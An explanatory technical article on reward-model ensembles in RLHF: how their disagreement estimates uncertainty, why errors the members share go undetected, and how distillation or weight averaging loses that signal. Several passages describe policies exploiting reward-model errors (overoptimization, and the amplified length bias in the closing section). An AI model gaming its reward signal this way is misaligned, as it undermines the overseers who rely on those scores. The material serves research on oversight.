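# Compressing model ensembles while keeping their uncertainty estimates

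## Reward models, ensembles and what disagreement is used for

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained for the same task. Its prediction is usually the average of the members' outputs. The spread of those outputs on one input, called disagreement, roughly measures how much the training data leave uncertain about that input. Engineers first valued ensembles for their accuracy, but disagreement matters at least as much for overseeing AI systems because it can flag a prediction based on too little knowledge. Many ensembles used for this purpose consist of reward models, the learned scoring functions that developers use to train language models toward human preferences. Running five large reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one, so researchers try to compress the ensemble into a single network, or have its members share most of their weights, while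 preserving its uncertainty estimates.

### Scoring responses and optimizing the score

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Its builders usually start from a pretrained language model and replace the layer that outputs words with a small output layer, or head, that outputs the score. The training data are comparisons: a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the picks to the scores:

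P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means that y wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response that the rater preferred. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that, because only the gap enters the formula, adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the fit. This doesn't matter within a single reward model, but it makes the raw scores of several models hard to compare.

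Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a language model, the policy π, to produce responses that score well. The usual objective has two terms:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the policy before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses from the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours responses the old one would rarely have given. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) restates the known solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Because the score r(x, y) is in the exponent, a response that the reward model overrates by β gets about 2.7 times the weight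 it should have relative to the others.

Best-of-n is simpler and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It samples n responses, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The conventional figure for how far this moves the output from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Sixteen samples give about 1.8 nats, and each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, stopped at 12,500 samples per prompt, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours of GPU time.

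### Overoptimization

A reward model approximates human judgment, and optimizing hard against it eventually stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this systematically. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and defined its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked both its score and the gold reward.

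The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a decline called overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n, which peaks at d = a/(2b), and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning. The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies and more data both gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they extended the data to n = 60,000.

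It is less obvious why the gold score falls instead of leveling off. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. It would rise more slowly because some of the optimization would go into selecting responses whose noise happened to be high. The observed decline therefore requires some other kind of error. A common explanation, repeated in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is that strong optimization leads the policy to produce kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on surface features.

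The KL penalty is the standard way to keep a policy from moving too far from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments it acted like early stopping, because the policy halted at a smaller distance but its gold score at any given distance was no better. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give more guidance on where to stop. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. In their theory, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number, so ten times the data adds about 2.3 nats. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a policy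 trained by reinforcement learning.

Even a well-chosen KL budget counts every departure from the original policy at the same rate. Some departures are improvements, and ideally training would allow those where the reward model is reliable. This requires an estimate of the reward model's reliability on each response, which usually comes from an ensemble.

### How members come to differ

The standard way to build an ensemble comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Several copies of a network are trained on the full dataset, each with its own random starting weights and order of examples, and their predictions are averaged. The default is five copies. The paper also tested the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset for each copy by sampling with replacement, but this made results worse. A bootstrap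 sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each copy has less data to learn from.

Reward models complicate ensembling because they start from pretrained weights. In the five-member ensembles of Coste and colleagues, changing the random seed changed only the initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the data, so all five members shared everything the language model had learned in pretraining. To see how much this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different seeds, and fine-tuned each of them five times. The 25 reward models at each size performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. At the smallest size, their mean accuracy on a summarization task was 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses,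 their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and they tended to overrate the responses that others from that run scored highest.

An ensemble that varies only the seed leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the training data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured both sources on four classification tasks. The part due to resampling the data was 11% as large as the part due to seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. It was 30% on the much larger image set ImageNet, 37% on a set of news articles, and 66% on a medical set with only 900 training images. Seeds contributed more on all four tasks, which helps explain why varying only the seed works. But these were classifiers, not reward models, and the medical result suggests caution where labels are scarce,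 as human preference labels often are.

### Measuring disagreement

Ensemble disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data or a better model. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome itself. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% and be quite unsure of that figure for lack of data. Preference data contain a lot of aleatoric uncertainty, since human raters often disagree about 25% of the time, and collecting more labels does not make them agree. The boundary between the two kinds is partly a choice, though. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that the same variability can count as either kind,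 depending on the model class and its input features.

For reward scores the usual measure is the variance across the M members, or its square root:

variance = (1/(M − 1)) · Σ (rₘ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))², where r̄ is the members' average

Because the Bradley–Terry model leaves a constant free for each prompt, two members can rank every response identically and still show a large variance if one scores them all three points higher. Eisenstein and colleagues pin down the constant by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Taking the variance of the score gap between two responses also works, since the constant cancels.

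Five members also give a noisy estimate of the variance. Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at √(2/(M − 1)) for M members, which is 71% for five. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 members.

When members output probabilities, the common measure is a mutual information:

disagreement = H(average of the members' predictions) − average of H(each member's prediction)

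H is the entropy, which is largest when a prediction is spread evenly over the options. Suppose two members predict which of two responses a rater will prefer. If both give the first response a 50% chance, the average prediction and each member's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit. The difference is zero because the members agree, even though both are uncertain. If one gives the first response 90% and the other gives it 10%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are disagreement, which can't be detected from the average alone because the average is 50% in both cases.

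*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several known faults of mutual information, including that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance and that existing estimators of it perform near-randomly once the outcome is noticeably noisy. Preference data are noisy in this way, so a high or low value there is somewhat suspect. Both measures also miss any error that all members make in the same direction, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives formally.

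### What overseers do with it

One use of disagreement is conservative optimization, which lowers the reward where ensemble members disagree so that the policy gains little from responses that get high scores from only some of them.

Drift detection uses disagreement between ensemble members after deployment to detect inputs that may differ from the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The ensemble's predictions became much less certain, and its members disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit. They agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Disagreement can therefore miss an unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one.

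The remaining use is deciding when to ask a human. A system acts on its own when its uncertainty is below a threshold and hands other cases to a person or to a stronger, more expensive model. Developers can use the same signal earlier, to choose which comparisons raters should label. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, lists several such schemes. It matters here that the signal is epistemic, because one more rater's answer will not settle a question on which raters are evenly split.

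### The cost, and what a substitute must keep

Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but say their main limitation is that M members need M times the compute, memory and storage of one. In RLHF, the extra compute is needed throughout training, because every member has to score every response that the policy samples. Coste and colleagues, however, consider fine-tuning several copies of an existing model inexpensive compared with pretraining one larger reward model. That argument does not cover ensembles whose members are pretrained separately, which are more diverse. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) treats even ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen network, as an overhead worth avoiding.

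A substitute that needs less compute than the full ensemble can reproduce some of its properties and not others. The average prediction is enough if the goal is a better score. A penalty on uncertain rewards, however, depends directly on the size of the spread. If the substitute gives half the true variance everywhere, it halves the penalty unless someone retunes it.

A substitute that halves every variance still ranks inputs by spread exactly as the ensemble does. One that reports the same typical variance for every input gets the overall size of the spread right but can't rank the inputs. Sending the most doubtful tenth of cases to a human requires only the ranking. Jain and Bates note that many standard tests, such as those for detecting outliers, also check only the ranking.

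The fourth property is behaviour far from the training data. It is the hardest to check because a substitute can match the ensemble on familiar inputs and still go wrong on others. This matters for reward models because RLHF moves the policy toward unfamiliar responses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that agreement between their reward models fell as RLHF proceeded, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A compressed ensemble that reproduces the spread only on ordinary responses would lose this warning sign at the stage of training when the full ensemble disagrees most.

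## What disagreement can and cannot reveal about error

A compressed ensemble can at best reproduce the full ensemble's outputs, so any error that doesn't show up in the spread of those outputs will also go undetected after compression. The amount of undetected error depends mainly on how often the members make the same mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab, derives this relationship for models that score responses.

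### Shared and individual error

Suppose M members score responses on a common scale. Afrin and Shihab write the score from member m as

rₘ(x, y) = q(x, y) + bₘ(x) + eₘ(x, y)

Here q is the true quality of response y, bₘ is an offset that member m adds to every response to prompt x, and eₘ is an error that varies between responses and averages zero over the policy's responses. The offset corresponds to the constant that the Bradley–Terry model leaves free for each prompt, and the formulas below omit it.

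Member m's error is eₘ = c + uₘ, where c is the same for all members and uₘ differs between them. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, that error is part of c, while an error caused by one member's random seed is part of uₘ. If the two parts are independent and each member's error has variance σ², the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ = Var(c)/σ², the fraction of the variance that comes from c.

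Now average the M errors. The variance of their sum contains M variances of σ² each and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by M² gives

variance of the averaged error = σ²(1/M + (M − 1)ρ/M)

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Quality and the shared error c are the same in every score, so both drop out of these distances. What remains is the average of the squared errors minus the square of the average error. The first has expected value σ² and the second is the variance above, so

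expected disagreement = σ²(M − 1)(1 − ρ)/M

(This version divides by M. Dividing by M − 1, as in the variance formula of the previous section, gives σ²(1 − ρ).) The two quantities add up to σ², so for a given σ², higher correlation raises the averaged error by the same amount that it lowers disagreement.

A related figure is the effective number of members, M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ), which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for survey samples in 1965. It is the number of independent members whose average would be as accurate. For four members with σ² = 1:

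| Correlation ρ | Variance of the averaged error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.1 |

At ρ = 0.9 the average is hardly better than a single member, yet the members disagree only a tenth as much as independent ones would. Adding members doesn't solve this, because as M grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and the variance of the averaged error approaches ρσ², the variance of c.

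Disagreement is still useful if ρ is about the same for every response and only σ² varies. Disagreement and the averaged error then increase together, so ranking responses by one also ranks them by the other. This ranking is unreliable when ρ also varies. With four members, a response with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.9 has half the expected disagreement of one with σ² = 0.2 and ρ = 0 (0.075 against 0.15), but more than 18 times the variance in its averaged error (0.925 against 0.05). Optimization against the average may well lead toward responses of the first kind, because averaging does not remove the shared error.

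### Why scores alone cannot expose a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic of the members' scores, whether the variance or something more complex, can detect the part of the error that the members share. A small example contains most of the argument. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give either of two responses, A and B, to a prompt. Four members give A an average score of 2 and B an average score of 1, with some spread around each. In one case, these averages are right and A is the better response. In another, A has quality 1 and B has quality 2, and all four members overrate A by one point and underrate B by one point. Each member outputs the same scores in both cases, so the spread is also the same, but in the second case picking the higher-scoring response gives the worse one.

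To prove this in general, let h(x, y) be any function that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves every score unchanged, and the new errors still average zero. The scores therefore fit the new account exactly as well as the old one. Any statistic that depends only on the scores has the same value under both accounts, although the shared error differs by h. In the example, h is −1 for A and +1 for B.

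A student trained only on the members' outputs cannot separate their shared error, c, from quality, so it copies c as part of the average. Even a perfect copy of the spread contains only u, the error that differs between members.

The proof leaves room for outside assumptions and other kinds of data. CARE, a method that Zhao and colleagues developed for combining judges' scores, can recover quality without labels if it assumes the right structure for quality and for the hidden factors that judges share. Logic can also reveal shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of language models judge claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" along with the opposite claim. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so two models that both accept both claims have made the same mistake, and this can be detected without knowing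 which claim is false. On three of the datasets, typically 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could certify at least 2–11% as false without any labels. It mostly could not detect the remaining shared errors, because when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look just like those of two models that are right.

Few open-ended responses have an exact opposite, so this check doesn't carry over easily to reward scores. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier on the models' internal activations to find false claims among those that both models accepted. Given one shared error and one true claim, the classifier ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets, where guessing would give 50%. On new datasets, the rate fell to 64–66%. Activations therefore contain some information about shared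 errors that the models' final verdicts lack, but extracting it required labelled examples.

### How optimization exploits the error that remains

The variance of the averaged error describes a typical response. Best-of-n selects an untypical one, because a high score is partly a sign of a large positive error. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect. Let v be the variance of the averaged error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. With offsets removed, the average score of the winning response then exceeds its true quality, in expectation, by at most

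√(2v · ln n)

The bound includes the square root of the logarithm because the largest of n draws from a normal distribution grows at about that rate. With 16 samples and the table's four members, the bound is 1.2 points for independent errors, 1.9 at ρ = 0.5 and 2.3 at ρ = 0.9. Going from 16 samples to 256 multiplies each figure by only √2.

The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the n responses, is at most twice the bound on the overstatement. If a response is selected over a better one, its error must exceed the better one's by at least the difference in quality, and two errors can differ by no more than the largest and smallest errors in the sample do. Both bounds are loose. In simulations with normal errors, covering 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of samples, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound and the quality loss never exceeded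 12% of its bound.

This slow growth depends on the errors keeping the same distribution as the search goes on. That is plausible for best-of-n, but RLHF changes the policy, and Afrin and Shihab say their result does not cover training that moves the policy to responses on which the members' calibration fails. Gao and colleagues also showed that independent normal errors cannot account for the falling gold scores in overoptimization experiments.

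*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the RLHF objective itself. It treats the ensemble members as independent draws from a distribution of possible training runs, and compares a policy that optimizes the average reward of M members with one that optimizes the mean reward over the whole distribution. The expected difference in gold reward between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, because policies that optimize similar rewards earn similar gold reward, and an average of M independent draws approaches its mean at that rate.

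The theorem holds whether or not the long-run mean is correct. A larger ensemble brings the policy closer to the one that optimizes this mean, which is the ideal policy if the mean equals the gold reward. But if every run inherits a bias from the same pretrained model or the same raters, that policy optimizes the biased reward. This matches the variance formula, where only c remains once M is large.

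The 1/√M rate is less informative than it looks for ensembles of ordinary size, because the constant in front of it can be as large as a multiple of exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute reward and β is the KL coefficient. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that expression is nearly five billion. This is a worst case, and the paper includes no ensemble experiments to show how much smaller the constant is in practice. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards and a policy that reaches the exact optimum.

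### Checking scores against an outside measure

Because c cannot be estimated from the scores alone, someone has to compare them with an outside measure of quality, such as human labels, a stronger judge or a program that checks answers. Suppose that measure equals q + η, where η is noise with variance τ². Subtracting it from each member's score gives eₘ − η, so every member's estimated error contains the same η. This raises the estimated variance of the averaged error by τ² and leaves disagreement unchanged, just as a shared error would.

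Afrin and Shihab simulated how noise in the measure used to compute errors affects the estimated variance of the averaged error. They used four members with ρ = 0.5, for which the true variance is 0.625. A noiseless measure gave an estimate of 0.621, and noise with a variance of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 raised it to 0.871, 1.121 and 1.626, respectively. A second measure with independent noise can correct this. Computing the members' errors against each measure separately and taking the covariance between the two sets cancels the noise. In the simulation, this kept the estimate at about 0.62 at every noise level.

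Independent measures are hard to find outside a simulation. Two reward models from different families, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so the models tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders. An outside judge would be most useful on these prompts, because no program can check the answers.

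The paper's audits of real reward models are small. In one, a panel of four reward models from three families scored up to 32 responses per prompt from each of two generators, which had 360 million and 500 million parameters. The panel's effective number of members was 1.56 for one generator and 1.49 for the other. The outside measure was another reward model, so some of the apparent correlation may be the kind of noise just described.

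Another audit avoids that problem by using GSM8K, where a program can check the final answer. The 360-million-parameter generator produced 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and Afrin and Shihab tried every combination of five reward models. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of selected answers that were correct by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also lowered the overstatement in the winning scores by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1. The ensemble therefore clearly made the winning scores less inflated, but it improved the choices only a little.

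None of the five alternatives to the plain mean chose detectably better answers. These included taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement and weighting members by their error covariance. The plain mean selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems, while a perfect selector would have reached about 37%. But this was only one task, and the generator gets only about 3% of its answers right. With so few correct answers to find, the test could easily have missed a useful difference between the rules.

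Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the theory into a guarantee. Their certificate converts an upper confidence limit on the variance of the averaged error into a bound on how badly selection can go wrong. The limit was valid but uninformative. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the median variance estimate was 0.017. In all 855 settings, the resulting bound was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores. A useful bound would need around 100,000 pairs.

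A pilot study of choosing training prompts by disagreement was also inconclusive. Over three training seeds, policies trained on high-disagreement prompts scored 0.023 higher with an outside judge than policies trained on random prompts (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069).

### How correlated real models are

There are few direct measurements of ρ for large reward models, but many for language models that answer questions or act as judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models agreed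 more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture, and also when they were more accurate, even if they came from different companies.

Those results measure agreement between discrete answers, but reward scores are continuous. Kim and colleagues ran one test with continuous scores, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Noise in the human ratings would raise that figure, as it would with any outside measure. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar figure with less room for this explanation. Its 15 small models estimated quantities that people usually work out roughly, and their average errors per question had correlations of 0.64–0.67 on measures that limit the influence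 of extreme questions. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' common error by only about 5%. At a correlation of 0.65, an ensemble of any size is equivalent to at most about one and a half independent members.

Disagreement also tends to become less useful for finding errors as models become more capable. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of models' mistakes, discounting the agreement expected from two independent models because of their accuracy alone. They studied 130 models and found that, between models from different developers, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. They also found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. A similar bias may well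 operate in RLHF, since a policy and its reward models often start from the same pretrained network, but the paper did not test this.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for panels of judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges and limits a panel of any size to the equivalent of about 2.6. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses as a reward model does, the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. Ambiguous questions only partly explain these low numbers, because on items where at least 80% of the human raters agreed, the nine were still equivalent to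 only 2.67.

Kohli also found that when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong in about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, and someone with limited time to review cases should look at the disputed ones first, but unanimity was not proof that an answer was right.

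Choosing members from different families is the obvious response, and it helps less than one might expect. Kohli's three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues explain part of the reason with a formula for two judges that accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Only the second term depends on the correlation ρ. In tests with simple classifiers that take the models' activations as input, pairing models across families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Adding a more accurate model can therefore help more than adding a more different one. Pretraining the models separately, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, is another way to lower ρ.

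The chance that all members fail together also matters for oversight, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that pairwise figures do not determine it. For example, three judges might each be wrong 20% of the time, with every pair wrong together 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.375. All three might never be wrong at once, or they might be wrong at once 10% of the time. The effective number of members is 1.7 in both cases.

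## Compressing an ensemble to its average

The simplest way to compress an ensemble is to keep one model that behaves like its average. Engineers can train a new network to imitate the average prediction, or they can average the members' weights. Scoring a response then takes as much compute as running a single model. Both methods lose the members' disagreement, and better imitation would not help, because the average itself contains no information about the spread.

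### Training a student on the average prediction

Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher, which can be a single model or an ensemble. *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 trained a single network on labels that an ensemble had assigned to a large amount of unlabelled data. The network performed nearly as well as the ensemble at a thousandth of its size.

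In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph to which a teacher assigns 72% cat, 20% fox, 6% dog and 2% rabbit. The label "cat" alone would leave out the resemblance to a fox. To give the smaller probabilities more influence, Hinton and his co-authors divide the scores used to compute the probabilities by a temperature T. At T = 2, the four figures become about 50%, 27%, 15% and 8%. The student uses the same temperature during training and T = 1 afterwards. The inputs for this training are called the transfer set, which can be the original training set.

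When the teacher is an ensemble, the usual target is the members' average prediction, q̄. If p is the student's prediction, the loss is the average over the transfer set of

KL(q̄ ‖ p) = Σ q̄(k|x) · log(q̄(k|x) / p(k|x)), summed over the possible answers k

Developers often add a second term that rewards the student for predicting the true labels.

The average does not record how much the members disagree, as the earlier example of members that predict a rater's choice shows. In ensemble A, every member gives the first response a probability of 0.5, and in ensemble B, half the members give it 0.9 and half give it 0.1. A perfect student outputs 0.5 in either case, although the mutual information is 0 in A and 0.368 nats (0.53 bits) in B.

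*Paying more attention to snapshots of Iterative Pruning* (2020) mentions an alternative loss, which compares the student with each member separately and averages the M divergences. This might seem to preserve more, but a little algebra shows otherwise:

(1/M) · Σ KL(qₘ ‖ p) = KL(q̄ ‖ p) + [H(q̄) − (1/M) · Σ H(qₘ)]

The bracketed term is the mutual information, which doesn't contain p and so has no effect on what the student learns. The lowest possible loss is 0.368 for ensemble B and zero for ensemble A, but both occur at p = 0.5. Someone monitoring training could estimate the members' disagreement from the remaining loss, but only for inputs in the transfer set. Squared error on reward scores splits in the same way, into the squared difference between the student's score and the mean score, plus the variance of the members' scores.

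A student classifier keeps the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A student that outputs only a mean reward keeps no measure of uncertainty, since a score of 1.5 could come from members that gave 1.4 and 1.6 or from members that gave −2 and 5. To distinguish these cases, the student needs extra outputs trained to predict the spread.

### Students that see only sampled answers

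Long texts have too many possible answers to list all their probabilities, so a common shortcut is to sample one answer per prompt from the teacher and train the student to reproduce it. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) examines how this affects uncertainty. It measures how much a single model's answers vary, not how much ensemble members disagree, so any loss it found would be in addition to the one just described.

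Their teacher was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on biomedical questions from the BioASQ dataset. They distilled it into ten students, each a copy of the smaller DistilGPT2. To compare the spread of answers, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, converted them into vectors and projected the vectors onto one axis. The students' distributions were noticeably narrower than the teacher's.

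Cui and Pei explain that a student trained on one draw learns one mode of the teacher's distribution. However, the single draw is unbiased, since the loss −log p(y|x) averaged over possible draws equals the loss against the teacher's full distribution. The narrowing therefore probably comes from limited data. The student fits the one answer it was given, and there is no second answer to the same prompt to counteract this.

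In the same paper, when 20 students were trained on the same fixed set of teacher answers, their answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the set-up. Cui and Pei also measured how much each model's answers varied on each prompt, and the teacher's variation explained only 7% of the variance in the students' (R² = 0.071). Using such a student to find the prompts on which the teacher was unsure would therefore be little better than guessing.

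The proposed remedy is to sample several teacher answers per prompt. The simplest version averages the loss over k answers. A more elaborate one combines the teacher's and the student's estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, so that the noisier of the two counts for less. With five answers per prompt, the results were:

| Training of the student | Similarity to reference answers | R² with the teacher's variation |
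|---|---|---|
| One teacher answer | 0.319 | 0.071 |
| Five answers, loss averaged | 0.353 | 0.138 |
| Five answers, variance-weighted | 0.365 | 0.152 |
| Reference answers only, no teacher | not reported | 0.151 |

The student in the last row, trained without the teacher's answers, tracked the teacher's variation as well as the best distilled student did. Extra samples repaired the damage done by single-answer distillation, but there is little sign that they transferred anything more about the teacher's uncertainty.

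Cui and Pei also trained simple classifiers on only the teacher's top choice. On Covertype, a task of predicting forest type from map data, a logistic regression student matched its teacher's accuracy (both about 71.7%), but its mean entropy was 0.408, compared with the teacher's 0.800. The student was therefore far more confident than its teacher, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. Cui and Pei treat the difference as insignificant because the two means, plus or minus one standard deviation, overlap. But those standard deviations measure how much the test examples differ from one another, and with 10,000 examples, each mean is uncertain by only about 0.003. On some smaller datasets, the two entropies stayed close.

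### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune M reward models from the same pretrained language model and average their weights into a single reward model, without training a student. Training still requires M fine-tuning runs, but scoring takes the same compute as with one model.

Averaging the weights of two networks normally produces a network that performs much worse than either. A network's hidden units can be reordered without changing its output, so units in the same position may serve different purposes in the two networks. Fine-tuning both from the same pretrained model avoids this problem because their weights don't move far. Ramé and colleagues found that any weighted average of two such reward models' weights gave a model at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their individual accuracies, a property called linear mode connectivity.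 This property doesn't hold for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights.

A first-order approximation shows why the result resembles an ensemble. Let φₘ be member m's weights, φ̄ their average and g the gradient of the score with respect to the weights at φ̄. If the members lie close together,

rₘ(x, y) ≈ r(x, y; φ̄) + g · (φₘ − φ̄)

The deviations φₘ − φ̄ sum to zero, so the mean of the members' scores is approximately the score of the averaged network. Storing only φ̄ discards the terms g · (φₘ − φ̄), which are the disagreement between members.

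The members still have to differ for averaging to help. Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training), and started the runs from different checkpoints of the same earlier fine-tuning run. They could not use separate pretraining, which gave Eisenstein and colleagues their most diverse ensembles.

Weight averaging also has the advantage of giving less weight than prediction averaging to features that only some runs learn, at least in a simplified two-layer model. In that model, a feature that a run learns with probability p gets weight p in a large prediction ensemble and p² in an averaged network. A feature learned by one run in five therefore gets weight 0.2 in the ensemble and 0.04 in the averaged network. To test this, the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels. The averaged network memorized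 fewer of the wrong labels than the prediction ensemble and was somewhat more accurate on summaries from new sources.

The main experiments used Reddit posts and summaries, with preference labels from a large language model, PaLM-L. A policy trained against six averaged reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse in quality but didn't raise the peak, possibly because the last four were less accurate.

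The comparison with a prediction ensemble is limited. To save compute, Ramé and colleagues tested prediction ensembles of only two members. Two averaged models beat that ensemble, but the experiment did not compare six averaged models with six separate ones. PaLM-L also judged the final win rates, so matching any bias in its labels would have raised a model's score. The results date from early 2024 and cover one task and small reward models.

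Under the p² rule, an error that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, while rarer features shrink. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each member relies mostly on length, the averaged model probably will too. Results in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which examines how RLHF can amplify a policy's biases, support this concern. The paper tested WARM and two other reward models designed to resist reward hacking, InfoRM and RRM, and all three scored biased responses higher than unbiased ones. Under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the share of biased responses rose with all three, but much faster with WARM. Under best-of-n, the three gave nearly indistinguishable results.

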